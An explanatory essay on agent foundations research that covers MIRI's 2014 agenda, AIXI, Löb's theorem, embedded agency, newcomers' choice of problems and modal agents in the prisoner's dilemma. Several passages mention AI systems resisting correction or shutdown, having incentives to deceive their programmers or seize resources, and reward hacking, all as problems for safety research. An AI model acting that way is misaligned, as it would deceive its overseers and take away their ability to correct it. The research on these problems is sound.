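# Agent foundations for newcomers: could outsiders tell what to work on and whether they were succeeding?

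## What agent foundations studies, and what a newcomer needs from a research problem

Agent foundations is a branch of AI alignment research, the effort to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. It studies agency in general, meaning what it is for any kind of system to form beliefs, choose between actions and pursue goals. Researchers look for precise, usually mathematical, accounts of agency and work mostly with definitions and proofs. A typical question is how an agent should reason about a world that it is part of.

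The field began at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) set out the problems on which MIRI thought work could start. In July 2016, MIRI added a note to its original announcement, *Our new technical research agenda overview*, saying that an anthology would carry the paper as *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. The new title, from which the field took its name, was meant to distinguish the paper from a second MIRI agenda on advanced machine-learning systems. MIRI's web page for the 2014 agenda described "formal agent foundations" as the basic concepts and theory most likely to help engineers build beneficial systems later.

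The name now covers more than that agenda. On LessWrong, a web forum where much of the field publishes, the topic page *Agent Foundations* (2026) defines the field more loosely, as being about "fundamental confusions" concerning minds that try to make what they want happen. The page has posts from every month of 2026 up to September.

### Why proofs rather than tests

Soares and Fallenstein motivated the work with an example from Bird and Layzell, who reported in 2002 that they had used a genetic algorithm, a program that improves designs by variation and selection, to produce an oscillator. The resulting design used the tracks of the circuit board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. A simulation with only the features that seemed relevant would never have produced that solution. Soares and Fallenstein concluded that good behaviour in tests is not enough for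 systems that can find strategies their designers haven't imagined. One also wants an exact statement of the problem the system is meant to solve, and a reason to expect that this system solves it. Researchers can work on the statement before the system exists, but the reason has to wait until then.

They took computer chess as their model. In 1950 Claude Shannon described ideal play as a search through the tree of all possible continuations. No machine can build the whole tree, but it is hard to justify confidence in any practical shortcut without the idea of it.

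Daily work in agent foundations is very different from experimental research on trained models, where researchers measure what a model does, change the training and measure again. In *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science*, Altair (2025) describes his days as reading maths books, pacing around, and trying to formulate and prove theorems. He never runs PyTorch, the standard software for training neural networks, and cannot think how it would help with his current work. He says experiments make sense in other parts of AI safety because their questions are about models that already exist.

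### Ideal reasoners that stand outside their world

The field inherited its standard of rational choice from economics. An agent assigns each outcome a utility, a number for how much it values that outcome. An action's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and a rational agent takes the action with the highest expected utility. For example, it prefers a 50% chance of utility 10 and otherwise 0, which has an expected utility of 5, to a certain utility of 4. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* traces the idea from Daniel Bernoulli in 1738, through the axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern in 1944, to early AI researchers, who came to consider a machine intelligent to the extent that its actions can be expected to achieve its objectives.

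Agent foundations starts from Ray Solomonoff's 1964 method for assigning probabilities, which Soares (2015) explains in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*. In this method, the world is a computer program that prints a string of bits. The agent sees the bits one at a time and must state, before each, the probability that it will be a 1. It first gives every program a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the program's length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight and simple worlds count for more. After each observation it discards the programs that got the bit wrong and uses the remaining weight to predict the next one. Solomonoff proved that for any computable source of bits these predictions converge to the true probabilities. No computer can carry out the procedure, because it covers all programs, including those that run forever without printing the next bit.

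AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, adds actions and rewards. With unlimited computing power chess becomes trivial, as *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) points out, but it is less obvious how even an unlimited machine should drive a car or babysit a nephew, since nobody hands it the rules. AIXI is a proposed answer. At step $k$ it chooses

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \ldots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \ldots + r_m] \sum_{q:\,U(q,a_1\ldots a_m)=o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

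The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The last sum, Solomonoff's, adds up the weights of all programs $q$ that yield a given series of observations $o$ and rewards $r$ when a universal computer $U$ runs them on the agent's actions $a$. The bracket is the total reward from now to the final step $m$. The alternating maxima and sums are ordinary planning, in which the agent takes its best action at each step and averages over the observations and rewards that might follow.

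Hutter proved that AIXI learns to predict its world, but *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) explains that the guarantee covers only the value of the actions AIXI actually takes.

Both ideal reasoners sit outside the world they think about. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons and has no reason to suspect that the game is running his brain. A real machine runs inside the world it acts on. Soares illustrated the difference with a toy problem he called the Heating Up game. An agent faces a box with ten prizes. It can take one, or it can crack the box and take all ten, which requires an enormous computation. But the box contains a thermometer and destroys every prize if the agent gives off too much heat. AIXI's framework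 can't represent this physical effect of thinking, because it assumes the agent affects its environment only through its official actions.

An ideal reasoner with limited computation still cannot consider a world that contains it. Suppose a Solomonoff reasoner considers only programs that run for at most $t$ steps between observations. To consider them all, the reasoner must itself run for more than $t$ steps. Any program that simulates a world containing the reasoner must then also run for more than $t$ steps, so the reasoner does not consider it. As Soares put it, the reasoner would "assign zero probability to its own existence".

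Solomonoff's problem was complete because he specified which worlds are possible, how much weight each gets, and how to score a prediction. Soares could specify none of these for an embedded agent, which is part of its world and smaller than it. He could not even define what it means for a program to "embed" an algorithm. There are now partial answers. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) offers a definition in which the environment can simulate any algorithm and carries out each step of the agent's computation by changing its own state. Wyeth and Hutter recount that researchers at MIRI had earlier developed a version of AIXI that is no longer more computationally powerful than the worlds it considers. It uses a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about machines that consult the same device. This agent still has unlimited computing power, which no real agent has.

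### Löb's theorem and the five-dollar bill

One more tool comes up repeatedly. A formal proof is a list of statements in which each is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule, so that a computer can check it line by line. Since proofs are themselves strings of symbols, a system strong enough for arithmetic can also prove things about its own proofs. Martin Löb showed in 1955 where this breaks down. Writing $\Box P$ for "P is provable", his theorem is

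$$\Box(\Box P \to P) \to \Box P$$

By Löb's theorem, if the system proves "if P is provable, then P is true", it also proves P. A consistent system can therefore prove that statement only for claims it can already prove. This is surprising because "if I can prove it, it's true" looks like the least a sound reasoner should be able to assert about any claim. The system's inability to prove this in general is a problem for an agent that must decide whether to trust a successor that reasons as it does.

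*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) works through a much smaller case in which the theorem also causes trouble. An agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and cares only about money. It knows its own program, which searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the 5, I get x, and if I take the 10, I get y". If it finds one with x greater than y, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10. Now let P be "if I take the 5, I get 5, and if I take the 10, I get 0", and suppose P is provable. Then the agent, given enough time, finds the proof and takes the 5, which makes the first half of P true. The second half is also true, because the agent did not take the 10, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. Hence if P is provable, P is true. The agent can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it can prove P, and it takes the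 5.

The reasoning contains no mistake, but the agent's counterfactual, its notion of "what would happen if I took the other bill", is faulty. Ordinary probability doesn't solve this, because if the agent is certain that it won't take the 10, the probability of any result given that it does is zero divided by zero.

### What a newcomer needs to know about a problem

A newcomer with a year to spend and no colleagues at MIRI needs to know four things about a research problem: what counts as a solution, how anyone can check an attempt and how quickly, what the newcomer must learn first, and who can tell whether a solution matters for alignment.

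Most of this is easy with a machine-learning benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A competent programmer can start this week and get a score within hours, and a higher score is better. Only the last question stays open, because the score doesn't measure whether the tasks were worth setting.

Goldbach's conjecture, open since 1742, is that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. A schoolchild can understand it, and either a proof or a single counterexample would settle it. But nobody expects the answer to help with AI, serious attempts take years of training, and a mathematician can work on it for a whole career without learning whether the approach was any good.

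Another open question is "what is a good counterfactual?" Someone can explain the difficulty in ten minutes using the example of the two banknotes, and anybody can propose a fix. A critic can refute the proposal in an afternoon by finding a case where it gives an absurd answer. But nobody can certify that a proposal succeeds, because the people who work on the question have not agreed on sufficient conditions for success. The proof-based cases even require reasoning about logically impossible situations, and Demski and Garrabrant note that this rules out most existing accounts of counterfactuals.

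It is easy to confuse whether a problem is well posed, how long a newcomer must study before making a serious attempt at it, and whether solving it would make any AI system safer. A problem is well posed if its statement fixes what would count as a solution. Wyeth and Hutter end one line of work with a conjecture that AIXI's probability distribution does not "dominate" that of a certain variant. They define "dominate" exactly, so the conjecture is as well posed as Goldbach's. But a reader needs a fair amount of algorithmic information theory to understand it, and nobody knows whether settling it would help with safety. The counterfactual question is easy to start on but not well posed. In *"We are confused about agency"*, Wyeth (2026) asks what it means for one system to reliably allow correction by another. He thinks this is essential if superintelligence is to go well, so an answer would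 be valuable, but his question doesn't specify what an answer would look like. Topping a leaderboard for a board game is a well-posed problem open to any programmer, but it may do nothing for safety.

Insiders disagree about which of these properties should guide the choice of problem. Wyeth thinks researchers overstate things when they say, as they often do, that everyone is confused about agency, and he is about 65% confident that the claim is simply false. He thinks they should identify the particular confusions that matter for safety and work on those. A commenter replied that expected utility is a paradigm with visible anomalies, as physics was before Einstein, and that the clearest anomalies are the best clues to its replacement, whether or not they are immediately relevant. The disagreement depends on whether a clean theory of agents with limited computing power exists, and Wyeth sees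 no particular reason to expect one.

If a problem in agent foundations does have a right statement, much of the work is finding it. MIRI calls this deconfusion. According to *Deconfusion*, a wiki page from the research group Dovetail, researchers have strong intuitions that certain formal objects should be definable but have not yet managed to define them. That explains why the field has so many badly posed problems, but it doesn't make it easier for someone to decide whether to spend a year on one.

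### Feedback without experiments

Theorists in agent foundations get feedback even without benchmarks, and sometimes it is unwelcome. For example, the most direct way to put AIXI inside its world is to let it treat its own actions as part of the sequence it predicts. People had generally assumed, without proof, that this variant fails. Wyeth and Hutter tested it on a very simple environment that copies the agent's last action back to it. They proved that for some sequences of actions, the probability the variant gives to the whole run of correct observations falls to zero, while ordinary AIXI's stays above a fixed floor. Then they applied a standard rescaling that makes the variant's probabilities sum to one, and proved that it now learns every deterministic environment of the kind AIXI considers, so the common assumption was half right. As they note, an adversary picks the actions in these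 proofs, and the agent might never pick those actions itself. How it would behave when choosing its own actions is still unknown.

That is typical of proofs, which can settle an exact question without showing whether it was the right one to ask. To judge that, Altair relies on his own sense of whether his assumptions match reality and on conversations with other researchers. His critics think this is far too weak. The longest reply to his essay, from a self-described outsider, argues that people remember the elegant mathematics that turned out to apply to the world and forget the much larger amount that never did. Experiments are how one tells the two apart. A defender of the field, answering IanWS's *Agent Foundations Reminds Me of Continental Philosophy* (2026), argues that nobody can experiment on a superintelligence that does not exist. That is true, but humans and today's language models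 do exist, and Altair's critic asks why a theory of agency should tell us nothing about either.

Altair's favourite precedent is the theory of computation, which Alan Turing worked out in 1936, before there were electronic computers to test it on. A commenter who had read Turing's biography pointed out that Turing was actually trying to answer David Hilbert's question, in pure logic, of whether a mechanical procedure can decide which statements are provable. To do this he had to turn the vague idea of a "mechanical procedure" into a definition, which is a clear case of deconfusion. But he had a well-posed problem to try the definition on, and other logicians could see that he had solved it.

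Altair answered that he still had the same impression of Turing, though he wasn't very confident in it. He replied to the larger complaint that the whole point of his research is to apply it, and that he will look for concrete applications once he has a theory that makes strong claims. He doesn't have such a theory after a little over three years, and he wouldn't be surprised if it took a few more.

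## The 2014 research agenda and its list of technical problems

Altair expects to spend years on theory before he has anything to apply, but Soares and Fallenstein's 2014 agenda promised problems on which a reader could make progress at once. *MIRI posts its technical research agenda*, the Effective Altruism Forum post announcing the paper, described the paper's audience as mainly technical, including AI scientists. On its web page for the agenda, MIRI said it hoped the open problems would guide researchers who wanted to start early on alignment.

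The agenda covers six topics. Four of them concern how to build an agent that reliably pursues whatever goals it has:

- Realistic world-models: how an agent can learn about a world that it is part of.
- Decision theory: what makes one of the available actions the best.
- Logical uncertainty: how to reason when one can't work out everything that follows from what one knows. For example, someone may know exactly how a Rube Goldberg machine works and still be unable to tell which of two chutes the ball will come out of.
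- Vingean reflection, after the writer Vernor Vinge: how an agent can trust a successor smarter than itself. It can't simply check what the successor would do in every situation, because then the successor would not be smarter.

The fifth topic is error-tolerant design, which includes corrigibility, meaning that an AI system does not resist correction or shutdown. The last is value specification, or how a system could learn what its operators want.

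### Four tests for choosing problems

Soares and Fallenstein looked for problems that were tractable, uncrowded, focused and unsafe to delegate to AI systems. They defined tractable problems as "open problems that are concrete and admit immediate progress". A problem was uncrowded if few people were working on it and ordinary AI research might not solve it. They left out program verification, which they considered crucial for reliable software, because it already had an active community. A problem was focused if solving it would help people build aligned systems in particular, not just intelligent systems in general.

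The delegation test depends on what an AI system would have an incentive to do well. A capable system with poor vision has an incentive to improve its vision, so its programmers can leave much of that work to the system. But if a system has an incentive to deceive its programmers, they can't safely rely on it to remove that incentive.

For a newcomer, the important test is tractability, and its wording changed between editions. In the first edition of *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) called a topic tractable if it contained concrete open problems on which people could make progress immediately. In the later edition, they applied the word to the problems themselves, which is a stricter standard because one good problem no longer qualifies a whole topic.

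Soares (2015), in *MIRI's New Technical Research Agenda*, indicated what progress would look like. He wrote that the research had to be theoretical but should be technical wherever possible "so that clear progress can be shown". His example was an "unbounded" solution, one that would work with unlimited computing power, to a problem that nobody could yet solve even with that much power. He compared this to Butler Lampson's toy models of covert channels, which let a program leak information through something not meant for communication. Lampson studied these channels two decades before anyone observed one in practice.

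An unbounded solution is a useful success criterion when people agree on what the computation should return, as they do for chess. People don't agree on this for many of the agenda's problems, and unlimited computing power doesn't help someone who can't say what to compute.

### Fourteen technical problems and a philosophical one

The agenda has fifteen boxed problems. Soares and Fallenstein labelled fourteen of them "Technical problem" and one "Philosophical problem". The philosophical one is what a person ought to do when uncertain about what one ought to do. The technical ones, in order and in plainer words, are these:

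| Problem | The question | What an answer would be |
|---|---|---|
| Naturalized induction | What is the problem of learning for an agent that its own world computes? | A definition |
| Ontology identification | Given goals in one set of concepts, how can one find those concepts in a model of the world? | A method |
| Theory of counterfactuals | What theory of "what would happen if" always picks out the best available action? | A definition |
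| Logical counterfactuals | If a fixed decision procedure chose differently, what would follow for other algorithms? | A definition |
| Impossible possibilities | How can a limited reasoner approximate a probability distribution over complete theories of logic? | A method |
| Logical priors | What are satisfactory starting probabilities for logical sentences? | A definition |
| Vingean reflection | How can an agent reason reliably about agents smarter than itself? | A method |
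| Löbian obstacle | How can an agent gain very high confidence in agents that reason as it does, without paradox? | A method |
| Corrigibility | What sort of reasoning reflects the fact that an agent may have dangerous flaws? | A definition |
| Utility indifference | Can a utility function let an agent switch preferences on demand, with no incentive to cause or prevent the switch? | An object, or a proof that none exists |
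| Domesticity | How can one safely give an agent an incentive to have a low impact? | A method |
| Multi-level world-models | How can a system build layered models from sense data, in a form that suits ontology identification? | A method |
| Ambiguity identification | How can one find the dimensions that the training data neglect? | A method |
| Operator modelling | How can a system model its operator well enough to extract the operator's preferences? | A method |

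Five of the fourteen problems are requests for a definition. A reader who proposes a logical prior must first decide what would make one satisfactory, because the box doesn't specify this. For logical counterfactuals, Soares and Fallenstein described an agent that plays a game against an exact copy of itself. If the agent had cooperated, the copy would have too. But the two researchers didn't know what to conclude if the other program ran the same algorithm in a different programming language, or made the same choice only 98% of the time.

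Utility indifference is the only question on the list about whether an object with stated properties exists. A reader can reject a candidate utility function by finding one situation in which the agent gains by blocking or causing the switch in its preferences.

The eight requests for a method vary a lot in how clear their targets are. Domesticity is really a request for a definition, because nobody can build an incentive towards "low impact" without deciding what counts as impact. Soares and Fallenstein asked how one could tell an agent not to affect the physical world when its own memory is physical. The box on operator modelling lists two numbered conditions, as a specification might, but a reader would still need some way to tell whether the extracted preferences were really the operator's. Impossible possibilities has a much clearer target. Logicians already had a standard account of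 coherent probabilities for sentences, as a distribution over complete and consistent theories, so the open question was how a reasoner with limited time could approximate such a distribution.

By the agenda's own standard, utility indifference is already concrete, and a few of the other problems become concrete once the reader narrows them. Researchers could make immediate progress on nearly all of the problems, if proposing a definition that others can refute counts as progress. Soares and Fallenstein similarly thought that progress was possible in the near future, but were less sure that anyone could fully solve the problems.

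### Two problems on the first morning

A reader who takes up the box on naturalized induction has to find the pieces that Soares could not specify for an embedded agent. Soares gave readers a starting point in *A Guide to MIRI's Research*, where he imagined a computer program called the universe with one function missing. The reader supplies the function, and Soares runs the program and scores the function by how well it learns what the original program was.

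Our reader can write a small universe of this kind before lunch and then go through the questions in the box.

Deciding which environments embed the agent requires a rule for recognising an algorithm in a physical pattern. Counting only programs with a gap that the agent fits into would leave out a program that simulates atoms, some of which form a computer that runs the agent. But a rule that is too loose will find the algorithm almost anywhere.

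*What is a simplicity prior over that set?* The reader can borrow Solomonoff's preference for short programs. The agent's code then adds to the length of the program for a universe that has the code written into it, but not for a universe whose physics gives rise to the agent. The reader has to decide whether the prior should treat the two universes differently in this way.

Two different programs can produce exactly the same history, so to score the agent, the reader must decide whether guessing the wrong program counts as a success.

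After a day's work, the reader has a definition and several objections to it, but nothing in the material provided helps them decide which objections rule the definition out.

The Löbian obstacle is easier for newcomers to work on, because its terms translate easily into formal logic. Soares and Fallenstein recommended starting with formal logic, since engineers already use formal systems when they need extreme reliability, for example in autopilot software. In this problem, an agent acts only when it has a proof that the action is safe, and its successor uses the same axioms and follows the same rule. The agent would like to argue that its successor does only what it can prove safe, that whatever the successor proves is true, and hence that whatever the successor does is safe. Löb's theorem blocks the second step.

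Giving the successor slightly weaker axioms, which the parent can prove sound, solves the problem for only a limited number of generations. Each successor must have weaker axioms than its parent, so an agent that starts ten levels up a hierarchy of such systems has only ten generations.

The opposite fix is to let agents trust themselves more, but this leads to a problem that Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, called the procrastination paradox in 2013. An agent must make sure that somebody eventually presses a button. Each day it proves that its future self will make sure of this, so it doesn't press the button, and nobody ever does. Soares said in his guide that a satisfactory solution must avoid both too little self-trust and too much. He also described a failed attempt by Paul Christiano and colleagues, who had devised a probabilistic logic that could reason about itself. Fallenstein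 showed that this logic was vulnerable to the procrastination paradox.

So a newcomer who works on the Löbian obstacle can get a definite answer on whether a proof is correct from anyone who can follow it, without sharing MIRI's intuitions about agents. A correct proof still doesn't show whether the obstacle matters for real systems, which would have to reason under uncertainty most of the time. Soares and Fallenstein conceded that the results might look like artifacts of formal logic, but answered that many of the same difficulties carry over to early probabilistic logics.

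### Poe, Shannon and the missing rules

Soares and Fallenstein acknowledged that much was missing. They wrote that it was not yet clear which properties of logical priors were desirable, or which were possible. They said a formal account of corrigibility "remains elusive", and they placed most problems about moral uncertainty in philosophy rather than technical research. They also acknowledged a complaint relevant to their test of focus, that decision theory and logical uncertainty sounded to some people like general AI theory. They granted that progress there might help in designing any intelligent system, but thought it would help much more with aligned ones. The first edition had a heading "What If This Work is Irrelevant?", and they replied that anyone who works in advance runs this risk, and that the alternative was trying to produce all the relevant theory at the last minute.

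They defended working on such unfinished questions mainly by pointing to the history of chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay comparing Maelzel's Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine, to Charles Babbage's calculating machine. Poe reasoned that gears can carry out a calculation because each step follows necessarily from the one before. In chess, he argued, no move follows necessarily from the position, and even if a player's own move did, the opponent's reply would not. He concluded that no machine could play chess.

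Shannon's tree of continuations shows where Poe went wrong. A machine doesn't need to know which reply the opponent will choose, because it can consider all of them. Soares and Fallenstein thought that researchers understood general intelligence about as well as Poe understood chess. On this view, researchers first need a description of the problem, and a practical program comes later.

The analogy is a good argument for looking for a description before writing a program, but Shannon had the advantage of knowing the rules of chess, including an exact definition of checkmate. A commenter on *MIRI research guide*, the LessWrong post that announced Soares's guide, made this point, arguing that Shannon would have been much less likely to find anything useful if he had looked for a formal method of winning at any game, including football, tag and twenty questions. Soares agreed that Shannon needed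 to know about chess, but he compared the contents of modern AI textbooks to the assembly languages of the 1950s, which Shannon did not need.

Another commenter, who said he was trying to build a general AI in his spare time, called MIRI's work "absolutely without value and irrelevant to me". He argued, by analogy with search algorithms, that theorists and builders should work towards each other. If there are $b$ options at each of $k$ steps, a search from the start to the goal examines about $b^k$ possibilities. A search from both ends that meets in the middle examines far fewer, about $2b^{k/2}$. Soares answered that MIRI was not yet searching for a design. It was "still looking for the target", a formal description of the "friendly" behaviour that a design should produce.

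That honest answer explains why so many of the boxes contain requests for definitions. It is also a reason not to call those problems tractable, because nobody can check a proposed definition of naturalized induction the way Shannon could check his idealised solution against the rules of chess.

### Reading lists and local workshops

MIRI put a good deal of effort into preparing people to try the problems. Soares, Fallenstein and two co-authors wrote six supporting papers between them, one for each topic. According to *MIRI's technical agenda*, the annotated bibliography that followed was meant to help people who had finished a supporting paper decide what to read next.

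The research guide was for people at an earlier stage, such as students who wondered what to study and professionals from other fields. MIRI published it to replace an older list of recommended courses by Louie Helm. Soares advised readers to learn some set theory, computability, logic and probability, and then to choose one topic and study it in depth. The amount of reading required differed greatly between topics. Corrigibility was so new that a reader could catch up with "a paper or two". Logical uncertainty required chapters from two probability textbooks and then five papers. Vingean reflection required first-order logic and four papers, with recursive ordinals as useful background for the later results. Soares warned that most of the remaining reports on that topic did not explain their motivations well.

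Soares described two usual ways of joining MIRI's team. One was to attend a workshop and get to know the researchers. The other was to read MIRI's research forum, find an open problem people were working on, solve it, and post the result. He admitted that the forum was mainly for researchers who were already "on the same page", and that its posts "can be quite opaque". A newcomer who chose the second way therefore had to find open problems in posts that were not written for newcomers.

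MIRI also encouraged people to run their own workshops under the name MIRIx. A workshop could be a few friends reading MIRI papers together, scribbling on whiteboards and going out to dinner, or a research meeting of several days on one problem. MIRI helped with basic expenses, and listed groups in Irvine, Seattle and Vancouver among those starting up or becoming more active. It had discontinued the programme by 2024.

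There is only a little evidence of who used all this. A commenter on *MIRI research guide* welcomed the recommended order of papers, having been "a bit lost about where to start" on an earlier attempt. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford hosted a MIRIx workshop on the technical agenda, but the people it listed were not beginners, and included Christiano, the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, and Katja Grace of MIRI.

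Two better examples are Soares and Garrabrant. Soares started with Helm's course list and later became a MIRI researcher. Garrabrant, later a co-author of *Embedded Agency*, was one of a small group who began holding workshops independently, before MIRI suggested the name MIRIx. Their cases show that a motivated outsider could enter the field. But both ended up at MIRI, so their cases are little evidence of whether someone who stayed outside could have judged the work.

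### The two agendas of 2016

In 2016 two groups published lists of safety problems that were closer to machine learning. MIRI's own was by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. It has eight areas:

1. noticing when training data leave a question open
2. imitating humans robustly
3. helping an overseer judge a system's actions
4. pursuing goals about the world rather than about sensor readings
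5. learning cautious concepts that exclude odd cases
6. limiting side effects
7. pursuing a goal without trying too hard
8. removing default incentives to deceive people or compete for resources

The first area is the 2014 problem of ambiguity identification, so comparing the two shows what changed. Soares and Fallenstein explained the problem with a training set that labels happy humans "good" and suffering humans "bad". A system might conclude from it that people value human-shaped things that look happy, and build animatronic dolls. It should notice that the data are ambiguous, and ask. But the box doesn't specify how many questions or mistakes are acceptable.

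Taylor and colleagues connected the problem to an existing framework, KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning. A KWIK learner keeps every hypothesis that is still plausible given the data. It classifies a new case only when they all agree, and otherwise asks a human. Taylor and colleagues illustrated this with an old story about an army classifier that had seen Soviet tanks only on sunny days and American tanks only on cloudy ones. A KWIK learner shown an American tank in sunshine would ask for a label, because the hypothesis based on tank type would disagree with the one based on brightness.

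Researchers could prove that, under certain conditions, such a learner asks only a limited number of questions and makes no critical errors. But they had efficient algorithms only for simple sets of hypotheses, and the proofs assumed that one of the hypotheses was correct. Taylor and colleagues proposed relaxing that assumption and extending the guarantees to richer hypotheses such as neural networks. In one earlier attempt to relax the assumption, the number of human labels required could grow exponentially with the size of the problem. A student of learning theory could therefore start from a known theorem and try to improve it, and other learning theorists could check the result.

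Some areas were less well prepared. To illustrate the problem of helping overseers, Taylor and colleagues described a system that writes novels and may have plagiarised them in a way that is hard to detect. They suggested training it to submit a report with each novel, such as a list of the works it had drawn on. But they couldn't say what form the reports should take in general, and thought much work remained before anyone would know which guarantees to ask for.

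The other list was *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues. Taylor and colleagues called it more concrete than either of MIRI's agendas. They saw considerable overlap with their own, but said they had spent more time on new directions and less on building on existing research. Amodei and colleagues listed five problems: side effects, reward hacking (scoring well without doing the intended task), oversight when human feedback is expensive, safe exploration, and situations that differ from the training data. They also proposed experiments, such as testing for side effects in a toy environment where an agent has a simple goal, like moving a block, and there are obstacles such as vases. The experimenter checks whether the agent learns to avoid the vases without explicit instructions. A programmer can build and run that test in a few days, although an agent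 that avoids toy vases may still do damage elsewhere.

MIRI's machine-learning agenda soon dropped out of its advice to newcomers. In September 2016, a note in the guide by Soares pointed to the agenda as a source of further research directions, but MIRI's revised advice of March 2019 did not mention it. MIRI now encouraged programmers to apply for workshops and engineering jobs, for which they needed no prior familiarity with its research. It sent people who were curious about its problems to *Embedded Agency*, and suggested Garrabrant's exercises on fixed-point theorems to anyone who wanted a problem set.

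Experimenters took up the problems in *Concrete Problems*. In 2017 Jan Leike and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, published *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of small simulated environments covering side effects, safe exploration and changed conditions, among other problems. The agent sees a reward in each environment, and several environments also have a separate score, hidden from the agent, that measures whether it did what the designers wanted.

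## Decision theory that can be run: programs that read each other, and a test set of Newcomb problems

Decision theory, one of the six topics in MIRI's 2014 agenda, already had software that a newcomer could run. In April 2013, participants at a MIRI workshop asked whether two programs that can read each other's source code can cooperate in a game where each would do better by betraying the other. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) showed that they can, and two of the co-authors wrote the software, which computes the result of such a game.

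The game is the prisoner's dilemma, played once. Each player chooses to cooperate or to defect without seeing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is the score of the player who chooses the row:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns a player one point more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. But if both players defect for this reason, they get 1 point each instead of the 2 each they would get by both cooperating.

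In the program version, each person submits a program instead of choosing a move. The program receives the opponent's source code and returns "cooperate" or "defect". One solution, known since the 1980s, is a program that cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Barasz and colleagues call it CliqueBot. It is unexploitable, meaning it never cooperates with a program that defects against it. But it is very fragile. Andrew Critch pointed out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) that two copies will defect against each other if a programmer adds a comment to one of them. A program could instead simulate its opponent and copy the result, but two such programs would simulate each other forever.

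### FairBot and PrudentBot

FairBot searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if such a proof exists and defects otherwise. The proofs are in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, and the search has no time limit. As long as these axioms prove only true statements, no program can exploit FairBot.

Two of FairBot's matches are easy to work out. CooperateBot always cooperates, which is simple to prove, so FairBot cooperates with it. DefectBot always defects, so there is no proof that it cooperates, and FairBot defects too.

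It is harder to see what happens when FairBot meets another FairBot. Each cooperates only if it finds a proof about the other, and one might expect both searches to fail. Let $A$ be "the first FairBot cooperates" and $B$ be "the second FairBot cooperates". From the definition of the programs,

$$\Box B \to A \quad\text{and}\quad \Box A \to B$$

Now suppose that "$A$ and $B$" is provable. Then $A$ is provable and so is $B$, so each FairBot finds the proof it is searching for and cooperates, which makes "$A$ and $B$" true. This gives

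$$\Box(A \land B) \to (A \land B)$$

The argument uses only the definitions of the two programs, so Peano arithmetic can prove this last line. By Löb's theorem it can then prove "$A$ and $B$", and both programs cooperate. Löb's theorem led an agent to take the five-dollar bill instead of the ten, but here it leads to the better result. Vladimir Slepnev found the original proof. The version above doesn't assume the two programs have the same code, so FairBots written in different programming languages also cooperate.

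Barasz and colleagues' one complaint about FairBot was that it cooperates with CooperateBot and gets 2 points, when it could have had 3 by defecting. To show why this is a fault, they gave the example of someone who has a cold and is deciding whether to go out. The virus could mutate and put him in hospital, where it would have a small chance of causing an outbreak, but it almost certainly won't mutate. The payoffs make this a prisoner's dilemma in which the virus plays CooperateBot, and nobody would cooperate with it by going out and infecting his friends.

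PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove two things: that its opponent cooperates with it, and that its opponent defects against DefectBot. CooperateBot fails the second condition, so PrudentBot defects against it. FairBot and PrudentBot itself meet both conditions. This table gives the score of the program in each row:

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
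| CooperateBot | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| DefectBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

PrudentBot looks for the second proof in a slightly stronger system, with the extra axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Without this axiom, PrudentBot would defect against its own copy, and the easiest way to see why is to compute the match.

### How to compute a match

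Barasz and colleagues call FairBot and PrudentBot "modal agents". A modal agent's move depends only on what can be proved about how its opponent plays against it and against simpler agents. A search through all proofs might never end, but a short calculation gives the result of any match between two modal agents. The software, written in Haskell, does this calculation. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) reports that it is fast enough to run tournaments between dozens of agents.

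The calculation can also be done on paper, using a series of levels that logicians call possible worlds. At each level, a statement counts as provable if it is true at every lower level. There is nothing below level 0, so everything counts as provable there, even a contradiction. One works out both programs' moves at level 0, then at level 1, and so on. The moves eventually stop changing, and each program's final move is the one it really makes. The extra axiom in PrudentBot's second condition means ignoring level 0 when checking that condition.

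These are the moves of the first program in four matches, with C for cooperate and D for defect:

| Match | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against DefectBot | C | D | D | D |
| FairBot against FairBot | C | C | C | C |
| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | C | C | D | D |
| PrudentBot against PrudentBot | C | C | C | C |

In the first match, FairBot cooperates at level 0 because every statement counts as provable there. DefectBot defects at level 0, so from level 1 on, "DefectBot cooperates" no longer counts as provable, and FairBot defects.

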